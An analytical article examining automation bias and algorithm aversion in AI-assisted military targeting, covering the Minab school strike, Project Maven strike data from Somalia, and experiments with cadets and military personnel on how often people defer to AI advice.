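Congress ordered the creation of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2022. Its work included updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Hegseth cut its staff, and the updates stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who began working there in 2024. ProPublica describes Bryant as a former special operations targeting specialist. Another former official told the Associated Press anonymously that the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

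Sources told CNN that Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. The command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, had earlier denied reports that only one person was doing this work but would not give another number, according to TribLive.

It is harder to show that the cuts caused this particular mistake. Bryant says people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, before the cuts. The analyst's note had also gone unseen for years before the cuts. A full team might have reviewed Minab before the war, or spent its time on other places. But the cuts removed people whose job was to look for such errors, which left the target analysts as almost the only ones likely to find them.

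### Over-reliance on AI

The role of AI is the most disputed part of the case. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti summarized that report in *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), which says the investigation found three causes: outdated intelligence, satellite images that were not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who reached the opposite conclusion about AI and calls the early speculation about its role wrong.

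The accounts may be less contradictory than they look. People created the false record and failed to correct it. If software then took the building from the database and put it on a ranked list, the human mistake would have looked newly checked, much as the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship looked like ordinary intelligence. An officer might then trust the old record more because it came from a modern system, which would be automation bias even though the original error was human.

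To establish whether this happened, investigators would need to know which system nominated the building, whether the approving officer's screen showed the warning about old data, and whether officers treated targets from Maven as already checked. The published accounts do not include this information. AI may have contributed, but the accounts do not support the claim that an AI system chose to strike a school or that its advice overcame a human objection.

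The ignored warnings were automated and correct. Rejecting sound machine advice is the usual sign of algorithm aversion, but CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings to save time, not because they distrusted the databases. Pressure for speed could have led the same officers to rely too heavily on software that supplied targets and to ignore software that slowed them down.

### The case for faster targeting

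Supporters of military AI can instead cite Minab as a reason to use it. One person saw the change, but nobody else learned of it because the systems were disconnected. The Decoder describes AI as the intended way to close such gaps. Software that compared every target with recent images could have marked the new fence and the playground long before the war, when nobody was in a hurry. It could also have searched all of the Pentagon's tools for notes about the building, which analysts with thousands of records to update had no time to do.

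This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, even if the AI is imperfect, but a weaker one for using it to produce targets faster. Semafor points out that automation also increases the possible number of strikes, and so the possible scale of deadly errors. If software halved the share of strikes that were wrong but allowed ten times as many strikes, there would be five times as many wrong strikes.

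More warnings alone would not have been enough, since commanders reportedly had correct warnings and went ahead anyway. Better software gives reviewers time and information, but whether they can use them depends on what their superiors ask for.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon usually replies, as Cooper did in March, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

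At Minab, a senior officer's approval was necessary, and someone gave it. But nobody involved in the approval seems to have used current evidence to decide whether the building was part of a naval base. That classification came from a record more than ten years old, and the people with the authority to review it were in a hurry.

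## How researchers measure shifts in authority

Reporters reconstructed the Minab strike from interviews and satellite images, and their sources still disagree about whether officers trusted the software too much. Experiments are easier to interpret because the researcher chooses the advice each person gets and knows whether it is right.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) makes a decision, receives advice and then decides again. Kahn and colleagues used this design at West Point in May 2025.

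The cadets first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten test aircraft as friendly or enemy, with some features partly or completely hidden.

The cadet then received a message with a teammate's identification of the same aircraft. The researchers randomly varied whether the message described the teammate as an AI or a human analyst, whether it said the teammate had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the identification was right. The cadet saw a reminder of the first answer and gave a final one. In another condition, the message said that the team couldn't reach the cadet, who moved on without giving a second answer.

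Researchers randomly assign the labels, so a consistent difference between how often people follow AI advice and human advice must come from the label. Without the human analyst, researchers could not distinguish deference to machines from deference to advice in general. However, cadets who got no advice had no opportunity to reconsider, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their answers without it.

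### The measures, on one small dataset

Suppose an operator classifies 100 aircraft in an experiment like this one. She gets correct advice on 50 and wrong advice on the other 50, and her first answer is correct for 70 percent of the aircraft in each group.

| | First answer agreed with advice | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed, kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 35 | 6 | 9 |
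| Wrong advice | 15 | 7 | 28 |

Her switch rate is 13 percent, because she changed her answer in 13 of the 100 trials.

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves towards the advice, and it requires a numerical judgment:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose she also estimates the chance that each aircraft is an enemy. If she says 30 percent, the system says 80 and she settles on 60, she has moved 30 of the 50 points toward the system's estimate, so the weight is 0.6. If she moves only to 40, the weight is 0.2 and she still calls the aircraft friendly. If the weight is 0.6 every time she switches and 0.2 every time she keeps her answer, the average over the 50 disagreements is 0.30. The switch rate does not capture the advice's influence in the 37 disagreements where she kept her answer but moved her estimate.

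Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations she followed after first disagreeing with them, which is 7 out of 35, or 20 percent. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations she rejected after first disagreeing with them, which is 9 out of 15, or 60 percent.

Signal-detection theory separates two possible reasons for these errors. She may be bad at telling right advice from wrong, or she may be too ready or too reluctant to switch. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations she switches to (40 percent) and *F* the share of wrong ones she switches to (20 percent), counting only disagreements. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

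sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59

response bias *c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) = 0.55

A sensitivity of zero would mean she followed right and wrong advice equally often. The positive response bias means she is reluctant to switch, whatever the quality of the advice.

A hypothetical second operator faces the same disagreements and follows 9 of the 15 right recommendations and 13 of the 35 wrong ones. His sensitivity is 0.58, almost the same as hers, but his bias is only 0.04. He rejects less right advice than she does but accepts more wrong advice, making 19 such errors in total to her 16. A training course that only made her more willing to trust the system would give her results like his.

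### The choice of denominator

The same behaviour can look very different depending on which trials the researcher divides by.

| Divided by | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 trials | 7% | 9% |
| The 50 trials with that kind of advice | 14% | 18% |
| Disagreements with that kind of advice | 20% | 60% |

The first two rows suggest that she accepts wrong advice about as often as she rejects right advice. The last row shows that when she disagrees with the system, she is three times as likely to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. Disagreements are the right denominator for measuring authority because only they show whose judgment prevails.

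How often people appear to follow wrong AI advice depends on which trials researchers count. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 percent for a similar sample of the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for individual differences, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. A reader who saw only the 3.9 percent figure might think cadets accepted one wrong recommendation in 25, when they accepted about one in 12.

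The study's figure for algorithm aversion among cadets, 44.4 percent, probably has a bigger problem, which is that it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice they already agreed with. The study counts a cadet as following advice only if the cadet switched to match it. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easier trials should have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. About half of the 516 should have had correct advice, so the 229 trials counted as aversion would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That seems unlikely, because they had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly.

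Counting the invented operator's trials this way also gives 44 percent, because it adds the 35 trials in which she already agreed with correct advice to the nine in which she rejected it. Much of the reported aversion may therefore be agreement. Kahn and colleagues do caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system.

The share of advice that is correct also matters. In a choice between two answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so a participant who ignored all of it would lose nothing. Suppose the advice is right 90 percent of the time and the invented operator behaves as before. In 100 trials, she would reject correct advice about 16 times and follow wrong advice once or twice. She would probably notice the improvement and start to trust the system more, but researchers cannot measure that change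 in an experiment with evenly mixed advice.

### What each method can identify

| Method | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-advisor experiment | How advice changes a recorded first judgment | Behaviour over months and under orders |
| Conjoint survey | Which features of a system raise or lower stated trust | Whether people act on that trust |
| Replica interface | How labels and displays change approvals | The effect of real consequences |
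| Live simulation | How teams use a tool against a deadline | Causes, unless the organisers vary the advice at random |
| Wargame | How opposing players react to each other's choices | How often an outcome would occur, since few games are played |
| Interviews | Rules, pressures and people's reasons | How common a practice was |
| System logs | What staff opened and approved, and when | What they thought before they saw the output |
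| Accident investigation | The chain of events in one failure | How often the same people and system got it right |
| Strike-outcome data | Changes in the number of strikes and in reported harm | What caused the changes |

A conjoint survey asks people how they feel about hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey of US service members that varied nine attributes, including how the military used a technology and with what oversight. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, applied the method to AI for strategic decisions. The participants were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, according to *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), a conference abstract of the study. Such a survey can show that officers want more oversight, but not whether they would still approve a machine's list late at night with 300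 files waiting.

Replicas of real systems bring the experimental task closer to the real job. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. If people approve fewer strikes when the recommendation is labeled as coming from an AI, the label has affected their decisions. But where a strike scenario has no agreed right answer, researchers can't tell which approval rate was better.

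In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recorded whether participants fired in a simulation rather than asking their opinion. The participants, 81 Australian trainee officers, watched videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops, aimed a remote gun with a mouse, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of an image-recognition system, and some of those labels were wrong. The participants gave no judgment before seeing the labels, so the experiment can show only the labels' average effect. If correct labels improved some people's decisions and worsened others', the two effects could cancel out.

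Military exercises can include teams, which most experiments leave out. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a four-day simulated battle in which software developed under Maven gave targeting teams real-time recommendations, according to Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025). The Air Force wanted to speed up decisions and reduce staff workload. To measure over-reliance, organisers would also need some recommendations they knew were wrong.

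Researchers first need to know whether AI was used in a decision, and system logs, which ought to be the best source, may not record this. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the targeting technology.

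### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers without logs can still check whether outcomes changed when a system arrived. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) does this for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at a base used by US special forces. Airwars published the analysis jointly with The Intercept, whose version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

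The design compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's article, gives the counts in the first three rows below. The last row is derived from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
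| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

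The share of harmful strikes rose from roughly nine of 64 to 31 of 153, which is weak evidence that the true rate changed. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference that large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Strikes were already unusually frequent by historical standards. According to Common Dreams, President Obama ordered 48 in eight years, while Trump ordered 63 in 2019 alone. Looser rules could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike without any AI.

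Which strikes Maven informed is classified, so nobody outside the military knows. Maven might explain much of the rise if it informed all 153 strikes, but it can hardly explain the rise if it informed only ten. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept itself concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

The death counts also depend on which allegations are included. The analysis gives a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The four-year minimum can't exceed the minimum for the whole campaign unless the two use different standards of evidence, so the analysis probably includes weaker allegations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the data collection may have changed about halfway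 through the "after" period.

Other counts are much lower. Amnesty International, cited by Airwars, found compelling evidence of 14 civilian deaths between October 2017 and December 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in more than a decade, both from one strike in April 2018. Someone relying only on official figures would see almost no harm in either period. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, which will make later comparisons even harder.

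The same data could support a better test if they were broken down by month, which would show whether harm began to rise when the rules changed or only after Maven arrived. It would be even better to compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven did not arrive. Iraq and Syria would not be suitable, because Maven reached them in the same month as it reached Somalia.

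The analysis supports Shabibi's narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. It does not show that Maven increased harm, and it does not rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer while looser rules made them more dangerous. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but these data do not support that claim.

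Even a complete record of deaths would not show whether decision authority had shifted. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes two effects of decision-support systems: how they shape people's responses to a recommendation, and how they expand the scale and speed of attacks. Strike data mostly capture the second. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi writes, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers and maimed a third, named Barakat, although the US military rejected Barakat's claim. The AI's role in this attack is known, and it clearly determined what the commander was looking at. But nobody has published what else the commander saw, or whether the label on the vehicle affected the decision.

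### Threats to validity

Experiments avoid these problems with establishing cause, but people may behave differently in them than at work. Most experiments are very short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too little time for cadets to get used to a reliable system and stop checking it, and the advice was wrong too often for them to become complacent. The results therefore probably understate the automation bias of analysts who have used an accurate system for months. The survey also could not measure omission errors, because cadets never had a chance to notice something the system had missed.

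Cadets faced no real consequences for their decisions, and they earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course for completing the survey, however well they did. This could have made them careless and ready to accept whatever appeared on the screen, or more willing to trust their own judgment, so it's hard to say which way it skewed the results.

Students are also a convenience sample, not a representative one. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to volunteer. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the difference between them could come from three years of rapid change in AI. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology, but such knowledge may still affect how people feel about the adviser.

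The cadets had no superior asking for more targets and no colleague who had already approved the file. In Gaza and Minab, the reported pressure came from superiors and colleagues like these. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to test what happens when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than they should.

Participants also know that they are being watched. Dobos and colleagues told their participants that the labels might be wrong, and suspect that this made some of them ignore the labels. *Black Box Warfare* reports algorithm aversion among Israeli personnel, but when Schneier (2026) posted its abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a reader asked whether the personnel had acted differently under scrutiny. They may well have, since Lavender was already controversial and rejecting a few recommendations is an easy way to look careful. Researchers could estimate the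 size of this effect by comparing an experiment with the same unit's logs, but armed forces keep those logs secret.

### A study inside an operational unit

An armed force could measure authority directly if outside researchers with security clearance controlled how cases were randomly assigned and could publish the resulting rates. In a random tenth of cases, the software would hide its output until the analyst had recorded a judgment and a level of confidence. Those cases would give the switch rate and the weight of advice. In another random sample, analysts would search the raw imagery without the model's marks, which would show what the model leaves out and how often its users miss those omissions.

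To measure over-reliance, researchers need to see how analysts respond to wrong recommendations, but nobody should plant false targets in a live strike queue. The software could instead mix in archived cases with known answers and remove them before they reached a commander. Analysts would know that some cases were tests, but not which ones. Airport security services do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

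The researchers would need roughly 100 disagreements over wrong advice to estimate an over-reliance rate of about 20 percent to within eight percentage points. If analysts' first judgments were right 70 percent of the time, that would take 143 archived cases with wrong recommendations, or about a month at five a day. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the researchers would also have to add 45 correct archived cases a day to keep analysts from noticing a drop in accuracy. This would take significant staff time, and a unit might accept it only outside a major campaign.

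The log would also need to record which evidence the analyst opened, how long the review took, how many cases were waiting and which rules were in force. In exercises, commanders could randomly vary the time limit and the required evidence from shift to shift to separate the effect of orders from the effect of trust. Another team would investigate a random sample of both approved and rejected targets, because a unit that checks only its strikes can't find out which sound recommendations it rejected.

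The researchers could use the archived cases to compare the influence of the machine's recommendation with the analyst's. They would give two analysts the same file and recommendation and count how often their decisions differed. Then they would give matched analysts the same file with the recommendation reversed and count how often the decisions changed. If changing the analyst alters 5 percent of decisions and reversing the recommendation alters 60 percent, effective authority lies mostly with the machine's output, regardless of who signs the approval.

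## What experiments on military decisions have found

Most of the evidence on how people use AI advice in military tasks comes from simulations with students, cadets, soldiers and members of the public. In some experiments, participants gave up their own judgment far too readily, while in others they resisted or ignored the AI's advice. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in what participants could see and what researchers measured.

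### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, the aircraft task that West Point cadets later did. They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary, those who know a little would overestimate it, and those who know a lot would have learned its limits. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject become overconfident.

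Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, general familiarity with AI and practical experience into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people further up the index and fell to 16 percent at the top. When the model used familiarity alone, the rate rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 percent, and then fell to 22 percent.

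The evidence is weaker for the upper end of the curve than for the lower end. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The model's coefficients imply that the 16 percent figure is for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the coefficients imply a switch rate of about 19 percent, almost the same as for people who know nothing about AI. The model was also poor at predicting who would switch, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.01.

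Switching less often does not show that participants were better at judging when to trust the advice, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. Horowitz and Kahn report more direct evidence from participants who did badly in the practice rounds. The share of these participants' switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose which advice to accept, even if it has little effect on how much they accept.

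Participants followed a human analyst more often than an AI when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing, but followed the AI more often when told that the adviser was still in testing. Less skilled participants also switched more often after AI advice. Those who got no practice aircraft right switched over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every one right.

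Even with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. So many of them probably had no firm judgment for the advice to override.

### West Point cadets compared with civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared their 236 cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They had reasons to expect either group to rely too much on AI. Officers who need to decide quickly might rely on a machine, but cadets also study AI and expect to use it in combat.

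In the easier trials that contained wrong AI advice, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right against the civilians' 52 percent. They therefore had more right answers to abandon when the advice was wrong. If both groups did as well in the test as in practice, the cadets followed about 11 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them and the civilians about 35 percent, a threefold gap rather than a twofold one.

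But skilled people also have good reason to keep their answers. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, although scores from only five aircraft are a rough measure of skill.

Attention may explain some of the difference. A person who clicked at random would seem to follow wrong advice in 25 percent of the trials that contained it, not far above the civilians' 18.2 percent. The civilians also switched about equally often whether the adviser was extensively tested (11.7 percent) or still in testing (11.4 percent), as people would if they had not read the message. The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time for a tested adviser and 4.6 percent for an untested one. (The study's summary table gives higher overall switch rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

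The three years between the surveys could skew the comparison in either direction, because on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, more exposure to AI would make beginners rely on it more but experienced users rely on it less. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index, against 0.25 for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret the higher score as showing that the cadets were further along the curve towards good calibration. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, so people with scores like the cadets' should have relied on AI the most. The second study weighted the index differently, but the cadets would still average about 0.39 with the original weights.

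AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice in Kahn and colleagues' own analysis. Something else about the cadets probably made the difference, such as their military training, skill or care. Nationality may also have mattered, since the civilians came from nine countries. A survey of American students of the same age in the same month would have removed two of these doubts.

Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal rates of aversion for civilians (45.1 percent) and cadets (44.4 percent), and infer that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion. But both figures probably count participants who already agreed with the advice as rejecting it. If half the advice was right, each group switched to right advice in only about 5 percent of the trials. The cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct, so they may have accepted a larger share of the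 corrections they needed. The 5 percent figure is a rough estimate, and would change a lot if the split between right and wrong advice were even slightly uneven.

Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. Cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time when advised by an AI and 6.1 percent when advised by a human analyst. Their mistakes therefore seem to come more from trusting advice in general than from trusting machines.

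### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, found that the source of the advice did matter. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to judge proposed strikes using a replica of a real targeting system. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they expected that personnel might either defer to AI intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or distrust it because of its limitations and because it is unclear who is accountable for its errors.

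In an experiment that Shereshevsky summarizes, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI decision support system. The gap was largest when the strike was likely to kill many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

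If people think the AI is slightly less reliable than human intelligence, the threshold formula implies that their aversion to using it can grow with expected civilian harm, even without moral discomfort with machines. Suppose an officer believes that human intelligence is right 90 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. If a wrong strike does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 75 percent and the officer approves strikes based on either source. If it does six times as much harm, the threshold is about 86 percent and the officer approves only the strike based on human intelligence. Whether this aversion is a bias depends on how reliable the AI really is.

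Comparing approval rates by source also can't detect excessive trust in both sources. If participants approved 80 percent of the strikes proposed by human officers and 70 percent of those proposed by the AI, when only half of each were justified, they would have approved too many from both, but the comparison would show only aversion to the AI. So the finding of no automation bias means that the AI label did not make participants more willing to strike, but they may still not have checked the AI's recommendations well enough.

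The effect of detailed information is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints, explanations "promote more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. People may have started to judge the evidence instead of its source, which would be an improvement. But an explanation could also lead people to approve more bad recommendations, and researchers could not detect this from a higher approval rate alone.

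### Reversals in simulated drone strikes

The strongest evidence of deference comes from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran two experiments, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike had caused.

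In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot, which had warned them that it could make mistakes, then agreed or disagreed. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half the trials, regardless of whether the participant's first answer was correct.

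The students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and the online adults did so 67.3 percent of the time. Both groups almost never changed their answer when it agreed. The students' initial identifications were 72.1 percent accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the trials where the robot disagreed. For the online adults, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot disagreed half the time, so the loss of accuracy over the whole task was roughly half as large.

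The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-size machine in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, people reversed their decisions 65.1 percent of the time with a device that answered in a text box, compared with 67.9 percent with a talking humanoid.

Many participants deferred to the robot without being convinced. Students who reversed their decisions had an average confidence of about 49 out of 100 beforehand and about 48 afterwards, while those who kept their decisions had started at about 66. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 versus 2.85 on a five-point scale), although they never learned whether any of its answers were right. Deferring when unsure would have been sensible if the robot had been that good, but they were wrong to assume it was.

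Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. One important difference is that the symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke, so participants could check its answer only against their memory. For Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias requires that the person could have consulted the evidence, so these reversals would not count. They are still a transfer of effective authority, and an analyst who receives a name and a score without the underlying file is in a similar position.

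There was also no human adviser for comparison. People might have reversed just as often for a confident stranger.

Participants in both experiments were more willing to change their minds after identifying enemies than after identifying civilians, so the robot's disagreement was less likely to persuade them to strike than to persuade them not to. Because a system that nominates targets always recommends striking, these reversal rates may overstate its influence.

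### When the evidence stays in view

In the Australian shooting simulation, Dobos and colleagues found that the 81 trainee officers made equally good decisions, within the study's margin of error, whether the AI's labels were correct, wrong or absent. The trainees could watch the stranger approaching, and Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted what they saw.

That trust was not always deserved. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper footage, trainees made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. In the blurrier footage, they were right about cameras about 14 percent of the time. A correct label made no significant difference here, even though it should have helped a great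 deal.

In the other set of clips, trainees averaged about 95 percent accuracy, so labels could not have improved it much. The study also divided its 972 decisions among four separate analyses, so it could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points.

The result is not clear evidence of algorithm aversion either. Wrong labels were as common as correct ones, so ignoring all the labels was reasonable. Ignoring a system that was right 95 percent of the time would be a much bigger mistake, but the experiment did not test such a system.

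### Stated trust and actual reliance

In surveys, officers' trust in AI has been cautious and conditional. Lushenko surveyed the war-college officers in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. In the earlier survey that Modern War Institute describes, service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how it was regulated.

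People may follow a machine they say they distrust. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months on a course with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which saving more civilians meant more deaths overall. They chose one of five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, and the adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

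Cadets were about as likely to change their answer after getting this advice from the robot (48.8 percent) as from the human (47.6 percent). Yet several cadets wrote that a machine had no moral authority, and one explained, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". The cadets who objected were not necessarily the ones who changed their answers.

With groups this small, the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma also has no correct answer, so changing an answer was not an error. The influence did not last either, as 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved changed their answer again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answer. Tossell and colleagues did not include a group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes could have come from thinking about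 the problem again.

Unusually, the cadets in this study worked with the adviser for months instead of minutes. Familiarity did not make the robot noticeably more persuasive than the human, but the earlier work involved military tasks, while the final test was a moral one.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Could participants check the advice? | Human adviser for comparison? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
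| Horowitz and Kahn | Yes, in easier trials | Yes | AI preferred only when the adviser was still in testing |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the trials used to measure bias | Yes | No significant difference between AI and human |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Better in the version with more detail | Yes | Human intelligence preferred, except with more detail |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No | No | 58 and 67 percent of disagreements reversed |
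| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, on video | No | No significant effect of labels |
| Tossell and colleagues | No correct answer | Yes | About half moved, for robot and human alike |

The clearest pattern is that people deferred most when they had nothing left to look at, much less when they could compare the aircraft with a guide, and not measurably when they could watch the stranger on video. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people also switched their answers after AI advice more often in the harder trials, which hid more of the aircraft, by about 3.5 percentage points. The comparison across experiments is loose because the tasks and participants also differed. But it fits the view that people rely on advice when they are unsure, and it suggests that automation bias depends as much on the design of the job as on the person doing it.

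Differences in measurement explain much of the remaining disagreement between these findings. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people abandoned their own answer, while the Israeli experiments compared approvals of AI and human intelligence. An officer who gave in to most advice, but slightly less often when it came from a machine, would show overtrust by the first measure and aversion by the second.

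High stakes do not have a consistent effect, possibly because they do not always favour the same choice. In the Israeli scenarios, refusing a strike spared nearby civilians, so a cautious person would refuse when in doubt. Holbrook and colleagues told participants that any enemies they failed to kill would kill civilians, so neither choice was safe and the robot's opinion could sway them. They also did not vary the stakes, so their results do not show that stakes are unimportant.

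The experiments included many military participants but provide limited evidence on the effects of expertise. Only Kahn and colleagues compared military and civilian participants on the same task, and their groups differed in several other ways. The other military samples were mostly academy students. None of the experiments compared experienced targeting analysts with novices.

Four of the six experiments included a human adviser, and none of those four found a general tendency to trust AI more than the human. This challenges the common claim that soldiers defer to machines because machines seem objective. But effective authority still passes to the adviser whenever people follow advice without judging it, whatever their reason. A machine produces far more recommendations than a human analyst, so the same willingness to accept advice gives it control over many more decisions.

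### Survey aversion and quick approvals in Gaza

The aversion found in the Israeli experiments doesn't necessarily contradict reports that officers in Gaza approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, because people can be averse to an AI and still approve most of its recommendations. In the invented example above, participants who approved 70 percent of the AI's strikes were averse to it, but at that rate they would still approve 700 of every 1,000 names on a list.

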